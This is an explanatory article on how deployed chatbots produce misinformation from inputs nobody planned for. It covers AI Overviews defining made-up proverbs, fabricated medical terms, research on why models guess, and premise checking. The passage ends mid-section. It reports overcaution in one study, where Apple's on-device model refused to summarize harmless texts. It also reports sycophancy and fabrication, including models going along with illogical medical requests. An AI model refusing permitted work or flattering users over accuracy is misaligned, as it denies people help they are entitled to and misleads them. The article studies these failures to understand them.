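# Misinformation from Deployed Chatbots Given Inputs Nobody Planned For

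## What happens when a chatbot meets a question nobody planned for

A chatbot is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, programs that engineers train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue almost any piece of writing. Most of these chatbots' answers on well-documented subjects are right.

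Problems tend to arise when people ask a chatbot about things that do not exist, mix up the news, make jokes, or carry on one conversation for weeks. The chatbot still responds, sometimes with a false answer that includes names, dates and reasons. An *unanticipated input* is a question, phrasing or course of conversation that the makers neither tested nor designed for, and the person who sends it usually means no harm. *Misinformation* is false or misleading content presented as fact, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Documented cases include explanations of made-up proverbs, medical information about a disease that does not exist, and three weeks of encouragement for a false discovery.

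### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one but with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because of the randomness, two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

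The model's probabilities for the next token always add up to one, so the software always has something to pick. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". Now suppose a user asks for the plot of *The Ferryman's Ninth Umbrella*, and nobody ever wrote such a novel. The probability spreads over many more tokens, but the software still picks something, presumably a ferryman and then a river. Each word narrows down the next, and within a few dozen rounds the text has the shape of a plot summary. "There is no novel by that name" is also a possible continuation, and in a well-trained model it may be the most likely one. But the software selects it by probability, like any other text, with no separate step to check whether the novel exists.

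After this training alone, a model is poor at conversation. It may continue a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. This makes its responses helpful and long, but it can also favor guessing over *abstention* (declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known) and encourage *sycophancy* (agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy).

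The company puts a *system prompt* before the user's question. This text, which users normally do not see, may give the date, list things to avoid and describe a *persona*, the character the chatbot is to present. The conversation so far follows the system prompt. The model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the software gives it the transcript again each time, up to a maximum length. The transcript includes the chatbot's own replies, so a mistake in the fourth reply is part of the input for the fifth. Some products also add notes saved from previous conversations.

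Many chatbots now search as well. In *retrieval*, the software fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much this matters for recent events. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they asked six commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. The models in their comparison chose the right answer from five options 89 to 97% of the time with search on, and 51 to 61% with it off. Blind guessing would have scored 20%, so the models could infer a fair amount from older material and from the options themselves. But their training had ended before the stories appeared, and a model can rarely infer an exact quotation from that morning's news. With search on, most errors came from fetching the wrong page or missing the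 relevant one. When a model had the right page, it nearly always found the answer.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, are a large-scale example of such a system. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a custom version of Gemini writes them, working with Google's ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Each summary links to web pages, and Google intends for readers to be able to trace every claim to one of them. But an answer can include links and still have poor *grounding*, which is the degree to which the cited sources support what it says.

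The model receives one long text that combines the company's instructions, the transcript, any web passages and the user's latest message. Labels mark where each part came from, but not whether it is true.

### Kinds of unanticipated input

Six kinds of input recur in the documented cases, and one message can belong to several of them.

Some questions are about things that do not exist, such as a saying the user has just made up or a fictitious medical condition. Retrieval may not help, because the subject is a *data void*, a search topic with little or no reliable material. A search engine will usually still return something, perhaps a page about a real condition with a similar name, which gives the model authentic material on the wrong subject.

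Other questions contain a *false premise*, something untrue that the question takes for granted. "Why did the mayor resign?" assumes that the mayor resigned. If she didn't, any reason the chatbot gives is wrong, and a useful reply has to correct the premise. People ask such questions without noticing the error. Suzgun and colleagues point out that a real user might easily misremember a story or mix up its details.

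Events can also be too recent for reliable sources to have covered them. In the first hour after an explosion, there may be a data void that the next day's newspapers will fill. Until then, much of what a search can find is rumor. Early reports are incomplete, and reporters revise them as facts come in. Google says it holds back AI Overviews on some topics, including "rapidly evolving" ones, but as Xu and colleagues note, it does not publish the criteria, so outsiders can only infer them by sending queries and seeing what appears.

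Jokes and slang cause a different problem because the words are real but their intended meaning isn't stated. A joke may come from the user or from a web page. A sarcastic forum post has the same grammar as a sincere one, and retrieval can give the model both as source material.

A very long conversation can take a course that the chatbot's makers did not plan for, even if no single message is strange. After hundreds of exchanges, much of the text that the model is continuing consists of its own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. If those replies started from a mistake, much of that text now builds on it.

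Finally, either the user or the system can treat fiction as fact. A user who chats with an invented character may come to believe what the character claims about itself. A search system may pick up a parody or short story and summarize it as news.

### Why testing before release misses them

Companies test their models on large sets of benchmark questions, pay people to try to provoke bad answers, and often give a small group of customers early access. They can't try every input. If a message is twenty words long and only ten words would make sense at each position, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible messages, and trying one every second would take about three trillion years. Testers can use a sample instead, because a model that handles a thousand questions about imaginary towns will probably handle the next one. But a sample covers only the kinds of question that testers have thought of,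 or that are common enough to turn up by chance.

Tests can miss rare kinds of questions that a widely used chatbot receives often. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each user asks one question a week, and one question in a million is of a certain rare kind, the chatbot will receive about 1,200 such questions every week. Even a test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions would have a 99% chance of including none of them.

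People also write differently to a chatbot than to a search box. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, are about three times as long as traditional searches. A longer query can contain more assumptions, and any of them can be wrong.

Independent audits have the same limit. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries over forty days in March and April 2026. They drew the queries from Google's lists of trending searches, which is a sensible way to learn what many people see but misses questions such as one about a proverb that a single person made up. The questions in the BBC News study were tidier than most real ones, since each gave the date and came with five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's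 questions, scores dropped by 16 to 17% on average, even though the questions were still well formed.

Chatbots that retrieve information from the web also face the difficulty that the web keeps changing. A chatbot that answered a question correctly in testing may later get it wrong because someone has posted a convincing hoax, even if the company has not changed the model.

### Misinformation, disinformation, fabrication and repetition

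*Disinformation* is a narrower term than misinformation because it requires a person who spreads a falsehood in order to deceive. If a chatbot invents a book for a student who wanted a reading list, the entry is misinformation even though nobody meant to fool the student. The same falsehood can be disinformation when it is published and misinformation when a chatbot repeats it. For example, a propagandist spreads disinformation by publishing a false story, which an assistant then retrieves and gives as an answer to someone who asked in good faith. The assistant's makers did not intend to deceive anyone, but they run the system that delivered the story.

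That example involves *repetition*, the restating of a falsehood that already circulates. *Fabrication*, which many people call hallucination, is content that the model invents and presents as fact. Fact-checkers may have already dealt with a circulating falsehood, and a company can stop retrieving from the site that published it. A fabrication may be only seconds old, so someone who tries to check it will often find nothing for or against it and can easily assume that the subject is merely obscure. A fabrication can become repetition if a user posts the answer online, a search engine indexes the post, and another chatbot retrieves and repeats it.

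An ordinary user's odd question also differs from a deliberate attack. Some people try to get forbidden or absurd output from chatbots, for instance by presenting a request as a scene in a play, and they have good reason to distrust what they get. Someone who has confused two government ministers has no such reason. The wording of a message may not show which kind of person sent it. Suzgun and colleagues deliberately put false details in some of their questions and call that part of their study adversarial, but they chose details that an honest user could get wrong. A company can block an attacker's account, but it can help a confused user only by improving the chatbot's answer.

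### Search-integrated assistants and entertainment-oriented generators

Suppose the sentence "The tap water in Leeds is unsafe to drink this week" is false. If a product presents it as fact at the top of a page of search results, it is an error and could lead people to buy bottled water they do not need. The same sentence harms no one as the opening line of a thriller that a user requested, because the product is not presenting it as fact. The boundary is less clear if the user breaks off from the story to ask whether the water really is unsafe, and the chatbot, still in character, says that it is.

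A *search-integrated assistant*, such as AI Overviews, Microsoft's Copilot or ChatGPT with search, answers factual questions from live retrieval. An *entertainment-oriented generator* is offered for companionship, role-play or fun, and its output is not presented as a factual answer. The most important example here is Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. Its parent company called it an "entertainment platform" in a court filing that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes. General chatbots such as ChatGPT can fit either category, since the same person may use one to look up a train strike and then to write a limerick.

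Search-integrated assistants have a far larger audience than separate chatbot apps. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and AI Mode had more than 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users by October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion for ChatGPT is weekly and may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* attributes this to a method described in a footnote to a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. The method counted logins and browser cookies, so someone with two accounts could appear twice.

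Google shows AI Overviews automatically, without users having to choose them. In the trending searches that Xu and colleagues tested, they appeared for 13.7% of queries overall, 64.7% of those phrased as questions, and 9.5% of the rest. The researchers suggest that less experienced searchers, who are more likely to type a full question, may therefore see more machine-written answers than experienced ones.

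Character.AI is much smaller, though estimates of its size vary. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an October 2026 court notice in which a group of state attorneys general put it at more than 20 million monthly users. AI Overviews reach over a hundred times as many people. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company's own filings mention "tens of millions of users" in one place and about 163 million in another. The larger number includes past users. The company had filed for bankruptcy on October 12, and *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026) told users that the platform was still running while the company looked for a buyer.

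Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they did. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 42% use chatbots to search for information. One in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship.

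Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports a much higher overall figure, with 35% of 1,000 adults having used a companion app at some point. That includes the 10% who had tried one exactly once. Only 8% described themselves as frequent users, which is close to what Gottfried and colleagues found, but 8% of U.S. adults is still more than 20 million people.

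## Google's AI Overviews and the made-up proverbs

In April 2025 Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, an author, posted on Threads that Google would explain a saying she had made up if she added the word "meaning" after it in the search box. Tangermann reported in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* that the AI Overview for "peanut butter platform heels" linked the phrase to a scientific experiment in which peanut butter helped show how diamonds form under high pressure.

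Other people tried it with sayings of their own. Greg Jenner tried "you can't lick a badger twice" and posted the result on Bluesky. The AI Overview described it as an idiom meaning that you can't deceive someone a second time after tricking them once. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that the feature interpreted "You can't golf without a fish" as a riddle about having the right equipment, and suggested that a golf ball is a bit like a fish because of its shape. Some viral screenshots of AI Overviews have been fakes, but journalists at several outlets got the same kind of answer themselves.

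### How the badger got its definition

People who add "meaning" to a search have usually come across a phrase and want to understand it. The query then roughly amounts to "What does the saying 'You can't lick a badger twice' mean?", which presupposes that the saying exists, unlike a question about whether it is real. Dictionaries and language-learning sites define many real sayings but rarely include entries reporting that a saying doesn't exist. For a model trained on such text, a definition is presumably the most likely response to a question of this form.

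In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured how much a question's wording affects how often language models fabricate answers. They recombined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models about them, without web search, and counted every reply that didn't abstain as a fabrication. Six widely used models, all fairly small, fabricated 16.2% of the time when asked whether something existed and 33.4% when asked what it meant.

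The gap was wider for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from 2026. On a sample of the invented terms, it fabricated in 6% of replies when asked whether a term existed and 42% when asked what it meant. The terms were the same, so the difference must come from the question. It fabricated in only 14% of replies about when a term originated. Jung and Gonen suggest this may be because a question about a date has fewer plausible answers than one about meaning.

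AI Overviews search the web, but they can't find an exact match for a sentence nobody has written before. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) tested some new phrases, and the results page showed an AI Overview defining them even though it also reported no results for the exact words. The search could still find pages that matched some of the words.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, searched for the meaning of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane". The AI Overview explained it as a saying about forces too powerful for anyone to stop, and linked to two pages. One was a post about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event", meaning a rare and costly surprise, and the other was an article about coping with black swans. Neither page contained the saying. SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a similar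 result for "milk the thunder". The source Google cited explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk", and repeating the search later brought up different sources.

The model then has to write an answer using a question that presupposes a saying, some pages about other things, and whatever it picked up about proverbs in training. "You can't do something twice" is a common pattern for proverbs, "lick" can mean "defeat", and one well-known proverb is about being fooled once and then again. Nobody outside Google can tell which of these associations produced the badger answer, but together they lead fairly naturally to a warning about tricking someone a second time. Once the text begins "The idiom", it is very unlikely to continue with a statement that no such idiom exists. The answer can also include a made-up origin, because explanations of real idioms often include an origin.

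### A sensible reading of a saying that doesn't exist

The badger answer is a pretty good interpretation of the words. Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) defends the AI Overviews on these grounds, finding a good deal of logic in how they broke down each phrase to work out what a speaker could have meant. It also points out that new expressions come into use all the time and people mishear or misremember old ones, so it isn't always obvious which searches are nonsense. Its main complaint is that users may not be able to tell whether Google is citing someone else's explanation or making its best guess.

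The false part is the claim that people use the saying. Engadget also blames the assumption that the question was about an established phrase. A slightly different answer, such as "I can't find this saying, but it might mean that you can't fool someone twice," would have been true and just as helpful to anyone who had heard the saying somewhere.

An idiom's meaning depends on how people use it, and often you can't work it out from the words, as with "kick the bucket" for dying. If nobody uses a saying, it has no correct meaning, and the explanations vary. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* reports that two colleagues asked about "Never cook a processor next to your GPU" (a GPU is a graphics chip) and got different answers. AI Overview explained it to one as a joke about pairing a weak processor with a powerful graphics chip, or the reverse, and to the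 other as a joke about people who try to repair a graphics chip by baking it in the oven.

*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, counts a model's invented expressions as hallucinations rather than creativity, because readers may mistake them for a genuine part of the culture. Invented expressions are also harder to check than most factual errors, because a reference book can give the correct date for an event but doesn't list the sayings that people don't use.

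Nearly everyone who typed in these sayings knew they were fake. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that the silly answer to such a question is, in a sense, the correct one, because the user wants something funny to share and an accurate reply would be a letdown. He was writing about earlier examples, but he is probably right about why people asked about badgers. He advises researchers not to use such answers as evidence that AI systems need improvement, though he acknowledges that a less obviously absurd answer could mislead someone who sincerely wants to know.

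Jung and Gonen tested eight models on four types of question and found that how often the models declined to answer about invented terms and names correlated closely with how often they declined about rare but real ones (0.78), and much less with how often they declined about common ones (0.31). This is another reason to take the joke questions seriously, since a model that makes up a meaning for a nonsense term may well do the same for an obscure scientific term that a student looks up.

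### Data voids

In a statement to Android Authority, Google described the made-up sayings as "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches". It said its systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and that an AI Overview sometimes appears to offer "helpful context". Google also said that data voids are a challenge for all search engines.

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018, before AI Overviews existed. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) compares searches by how much material there is to find. A search for "basketball" has a practically endless supply of pages, and a random string of letters will probably return nothing. Problems arise between these extremes, when a search engine has a little material and shows it because there is nothing better. For example, Bing and Google both reported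 tens of thousands of results for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Most of the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that automatically generate a page for every town in the country.

Like the random letters, the exact sentence "You can't lick a badger twice" has no matches, but its words are ordinary, so a search still finds pages. Before AI Overviews, someone who searched for it would have seen a list of links about badgers and could have concluded that the saying was obscure or invented. An AI Overview puts a definition above the links, which hides the fact that the search didn't find the saying.

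Golebiewski and boyd were mainly worried about people who fill data voids with propaganda. The 2019 edition of *Data Voids* lists five kinds of void, including breaking news, outdated terms, and new terms that manipulators coin and promote. An invented proverb doesn't really fit any of them, since the answer can be wrong without anyone planting a page.

### Glue on pizza

The best-known mistakes in AI Overviews are from May 2024, shortly after Google launched the feature across the United States, and they came about differently from the explanations of made-up proverbs. When people searched for ways to make cheese stick to pizza, the results suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced this to a joke comment posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. (Google was paying Reddit $60 million a year for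 access to its content.) Another AI Overview included the claim that geologists recommend eating one rock per day, according to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*.

The pizza question was sensible, and the web has plenty of good advice about pizza. Retrieval found a joke comment on the right subject, and the model repeated its suggestion about glue without indicating that it was a joke. In the badger case, the model made up the definition rather than repeating one it had found.

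The question about rocks did run into a data void. Google (2024) explained that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that few web pages discussed the question seriously. But a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it from *The Onion* on its website, and the AI Overview correctly linked to that page. Requiring a source for every claim would therefore have blocked the badger definition but not the answer about rocks.

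In the same post, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because they show only information that top web results support. It said that errors usually occur because AI Overviews misinterpret the query or the language of a web page, or because there isn't much good information available. This is a reasonable explanation for the answers about glue and rocks, but not for the definition of the badger proverb, which no web page supported.

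Publicity can also prolong a mistake. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) describes a report by The Verge that Google was again recommending glue to people who asked how much of it to put on a pizza, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original incident. When reporters at Fortune tried similar searches in June 2024, no AI Overview appeared.

### Do AI Overviews still explain invented sayings?

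Google said in May 2024 that it had made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews. They included better detection of nonsensical queries, which should not get an AI Overview, and limits on the use of satire and posts by ordinary users. Eleven months later, AI Overviews still appeared for made-up proverbs. Google then told Android Authority that it had made further improvements to keep AI Overviews from appearing for data voids, which are searches with little relevant information available.

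PC Gamer got inconsistent results. A search for the meaning of "Never send an AI to do a human's job" produced a notice that no AI Overview was available, but a colleague's search for the same phrase returned an explanation that cited a character from *The Matrix*. An AI Overview also appeared when the phrase ended in "a man's job", but not when it ended in "a woman's job".

The cutoff is hard to set, because if Google suppresses AI Overviews for every phrase that few people have written about, it will also suppress them for genuine regional sayings. Jung and Gonen found a similar tradeoff in language models: those that abstained most often on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. They also noticed that web search often helps the current consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain, probably because a search with no matches suggests that the term is invented.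 That observation was informal and didn't include AI Overviews.

The most recent evidence about AI Overviews is indirect. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, October 2026) reported that they still often appear when Google can't find a matching page. For a string of gibberish, the AI Overview suggested that the query might be "a typo or random keyboard input" and offered to help with something else. That reply is reasonable, but gibberish is easier to recognize than a grammatical sentence made of ordinary words.

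In June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) examined a complaint from a Reddit user who had searched for "you mean a lot to me" to learn what the phrase implies. The AI Overview replied that the feeling was mutual. Mehta got similar replies to other affectionate phrases, along with some ordinary explanations. The system had mistaken a phrase that someone wanted to look up for a message addressed to it, so the wording of a search could still cause an AI Overview to misinterpret it in 2026.

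Neither Schwartz nor Mehta tried an invented proverb. Willison, SAN and PC Gamer did in 2025, but Google has since changed both the model and the search system, so it is unclear whether AI Overviews would still define a newly invented one. "You can't lick a badger twice" is no longer much use as a test, because a search for it now finds articles about Google's earlier explanation.

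## Fake diseases and invented medical terms

Google's explanations of made-up proverbs were unlikely to hurt anyone, but made-up medical terms are more worrying because a doctor or patient may rely on the chatbot's reply. These terms can get into a question by accident, through a typing error, a misheard symptom or a mistake copied from an older note.

### One invented detail in each case

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*, the inventions included a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Physicians checked the cases, which came in short and long versions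 with the same medical content. The researchers ran the cases with the models' ordinary settings, with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate, and with the temperature at zero, collecting 5,400 answers in total.

An answer failed if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it, or otherwise treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). It passed if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out a possible error, or didn't mention the detail. That last rule is lenient, because a doctor who had mistyped the name of a test wouldn't learn of the mistake from an answer that omitted the name.

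Under ordinary settings, failure rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest overall rate, at 53%, and Distilled-DeepSeek had the highest. The caution reduced the average across all six models from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Omar and colleagues found that setting it to zero made no significant difference, so random sampling probably did not cause the false explanations. In many cases, an explanation of the invented term must have been the most likely continuation of the text.

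GPT-5, a newer model, did no better without a cautionary prompt. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) inserted invented details into cases, and GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on them in 65% of runs. Adding a cautionary prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%.

A general caution doesn't identify the invented detail, so the models must often have already had some reason to doubt it. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a similar pattern, in which models went along with illogical medical requests even though they had the information they needed to object. The researchers blame sycophancy. But the caution may have worked so well at Mount Sinai for another reason. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that reacted to the caution by doubting everything would have scored as well as one that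 recognized the fake.

These failure rates also don't show how much harm the answers could do. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions, without web search. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% had at least one unsupported element, usually a citation that the researchers couldn't verify or a misattributed finding. Only 13.0% included something that could change a patient's treatment, such as instructions for a nonexistent clinical protocol.

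The models also differed less in their rates of serious errors. Between 73% and 100% of each model's answers had some unsupported element, but only 10% to 16% had a clinically important one. The scoring rules mostly limited serious errors to the 225 answers about invented things, so the rate among those answers was well above 13%. Allaf and Ozcan created their own severity categories after their main analysis, and another orthodontist might classify some errors differently. Still, an invented protocol could affect the patient, which makes it more serious than an invented reference that mainly wastes a clinician's time.

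### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for why models make things up, and a separate one for why later training doesn't stop them from doing so.

A model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to imitate a huge collection of text. Some things in that text follow patterns, such as spelling, so a model that has seen enough English can spell a word correctly in a new sentence. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so if a person's birthday wasn't in the training text, the model can't work it out, even from a million others. But it has seen many sentences like "She was born on March 7" and can easily write another.

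To turn this into mathematics, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from real text and half are false ones chosen at random. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is one divided by the number of possible false statements. The main result, in its simplest form, is:

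err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test statements it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| is the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

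For example, suppose real text mentions ten people equally often, always with the right birthday, but a model's training sample includes only six of them. The model learns those six birthdays. When it writes about any of the other four people, it picks one of 365 dates at random.

There are 10 true statements and 3,640 false ones, so the cutoff is 1/3,640. Each birthday the model learned has a probability of 1/10, far above the cutoff. Each possible date for the other four people has a probability of 1/3,650, just below it. On the test, the model therefore rejects every false statement, but also the true birthdays of those four people, which make up 40% of the true half of the test, or 20% of the whole. The six learned birthdays account for 60% of both the model's output and real text, so δ is zero. The formula gives 2 × 0.20 − 10/3,640 − 0, or about 0.397, so at least 39.7% of the model's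 statements are false. The actual figure is 39.9%, because the model writes about the four unfamiliar people 40% of the time and gives the right date once in 365 tries.

The model could avoid all of these errors by writing "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise have written about one of the four. But real text in this example never contains that sentence, so δ would rise to 0.4 and the lower bound would disappear. Pretraining discourages this because it rewards matching the text, which keeps δ small.

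Researchers can't list every fact missing from real training data, but they can estimate how many are missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a large share of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. When 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their estimate assumes that the training text contains no errors, although real text contains many.

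A question about "serum neurostatin" is even harder for a chatbot than one about an unknown birthday, because the term is invented and no description of it could be right. As with made-up proverbs, the training text presumably contains few examples of someone answering that no such thing exists.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high score should want the model to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have rated "I don't know" below an answer with made-up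 details.

They propose that test instructions include a confidence target. For example, a model might be instructed to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, with one point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a mistake. For a target of *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), or 3 points at 75%. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake.) The random birthday guess would then lose almost 3 points on average. At exactly 75% confidence, answering and abstaining would both average zero, so the model should answer only above that level.

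Kalai and colleagues prove their claim about pretraining, but their argument about grading is based on incentives, and they didn't measure how much any company's training depends on these benchmarks. They also don't think made-up answers are inevitable. A program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never make up an answer, although it would be a very limited chatbot.

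### When a name seems familiar

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, determines whether it answers. They identified groups of internal signals that correspond to recognizable ideas and traced how these signals affected one another.

The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. A signal for "can't answer" was active unless a familiar name suppressed it. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan played, his name suppressed the signal and the model answered "basketball". The model didn't recognize the name "Michael Batkin", so the signal stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers artificially turned on the signals for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

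The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognizes a name but can't recall the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to turn off the default, even though the model apparently couldn't recall any of his papers.

This may help explain the medical results. "Cardiac", "spiral" and "sign" are all common words in medical writing, and the rest of the case was realistic, so the invented term may have seemed familiar enough to suppress any tendency to decline to answer. But the Anthropic team traced these signals in only one model and didn't test invented medical terms.

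### How often current models guess

Leading models now differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual test, AA-Omniscience, that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

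These percentages exclude the questions a model answers correctly. A model that can answer 90% of questions and guesses on 60% of the rest will be wrong on 6% of all questions, and so will a model that can answer only 40% and guesses on 10% of the rest. Neither model can answer a question about an invented disease, so the guessing rate is a better guide to what will happen than the overall error rate. It is still a rough guide, because Jung and Gonen's work on invented terms showed that the wording of a question can change a model's rate severalfold.

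Small models that run on a phone or laptop are a separate concern because they often work without a search engine or any other outside check. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model that Apple lets developers build into their apps. The test used 110 unanswerable questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them and reported high confidence each time. Three other small models did this on 7.3% to 26.4% of the same questions, though the researchers ran those through an online service rather than on a device.

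Apple's model did decline some requests. It refused to summarize 18.4% of a set of harmless texts, including emails and news stories, while the other three models refused none. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged nearly 99% for both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help users spot errors. Pandey and colleagues also compared 15 features that a user could see, including the length of an answer and how much it hedged. Together, these predicted whether a confident answer was right only slightly better than chance.

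Asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness, worked much better. The researchers' software abstained if the answers disagreed. A fact the model has learned tends to come out the same each time, whereas a made-up answer may vary. In their test, this reduced confident made-up answers from 75% to 3%, and the remaining answers were right 83% of the time, up from 43%. But each question takes several times as much computing, and the app answers fewer questions.

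### The cost of checking every premise

Another remedy is to have the model list what a question takes for granted before answering, check each assumption and correct any that are false. Someone who asked how to treat bixonimania, a skin condition that a researcher made up, would then learn that it does not exist.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested several versions of this idea on four sets of questions, including one about cancer. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises gave worse answers to questions with true premises. The main problem was the fact-checking step, which tended to reject any premise the model couldn't confirm.

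Even Gemini 3 Flash with web search had this problem. On the cancer questions, it rejected 96% of false premises but accepted only 31% of true ones. On simpler questions that researchers generated from a database, it rejected 93.7% of false premises and accepted 76.3% of true ones.

To estimate how often false premises come up in practice, Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% contained one. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions, each with one premise to check, and 13 of those premises are false. At the rates for the simpler questions, Gemini would catch about 12 of the false premises and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones. At the rates for the cancer questions, it would still catch about 12 but wrongly reject 60 true ones, so a patient who asked a sensible question about treatment could easily be told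 they were mistaken.

When the researchers weighted the scores to match the 13% estimate, simply answering the question scored best. That result depends on treating an unnecessary correction as about as bad as a missed false premise. In medicine, a confident treatment plan for a nonexistent disease could be much worse than needless doubt about a real one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may also be more common in medicine, because patients often don't know the subject well.

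### A fake disease with published papers

Premise checking also depends on the checker's sources. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a fake eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how false information gets into language models. It supposedly causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids in people who spend too much time in front of screens.

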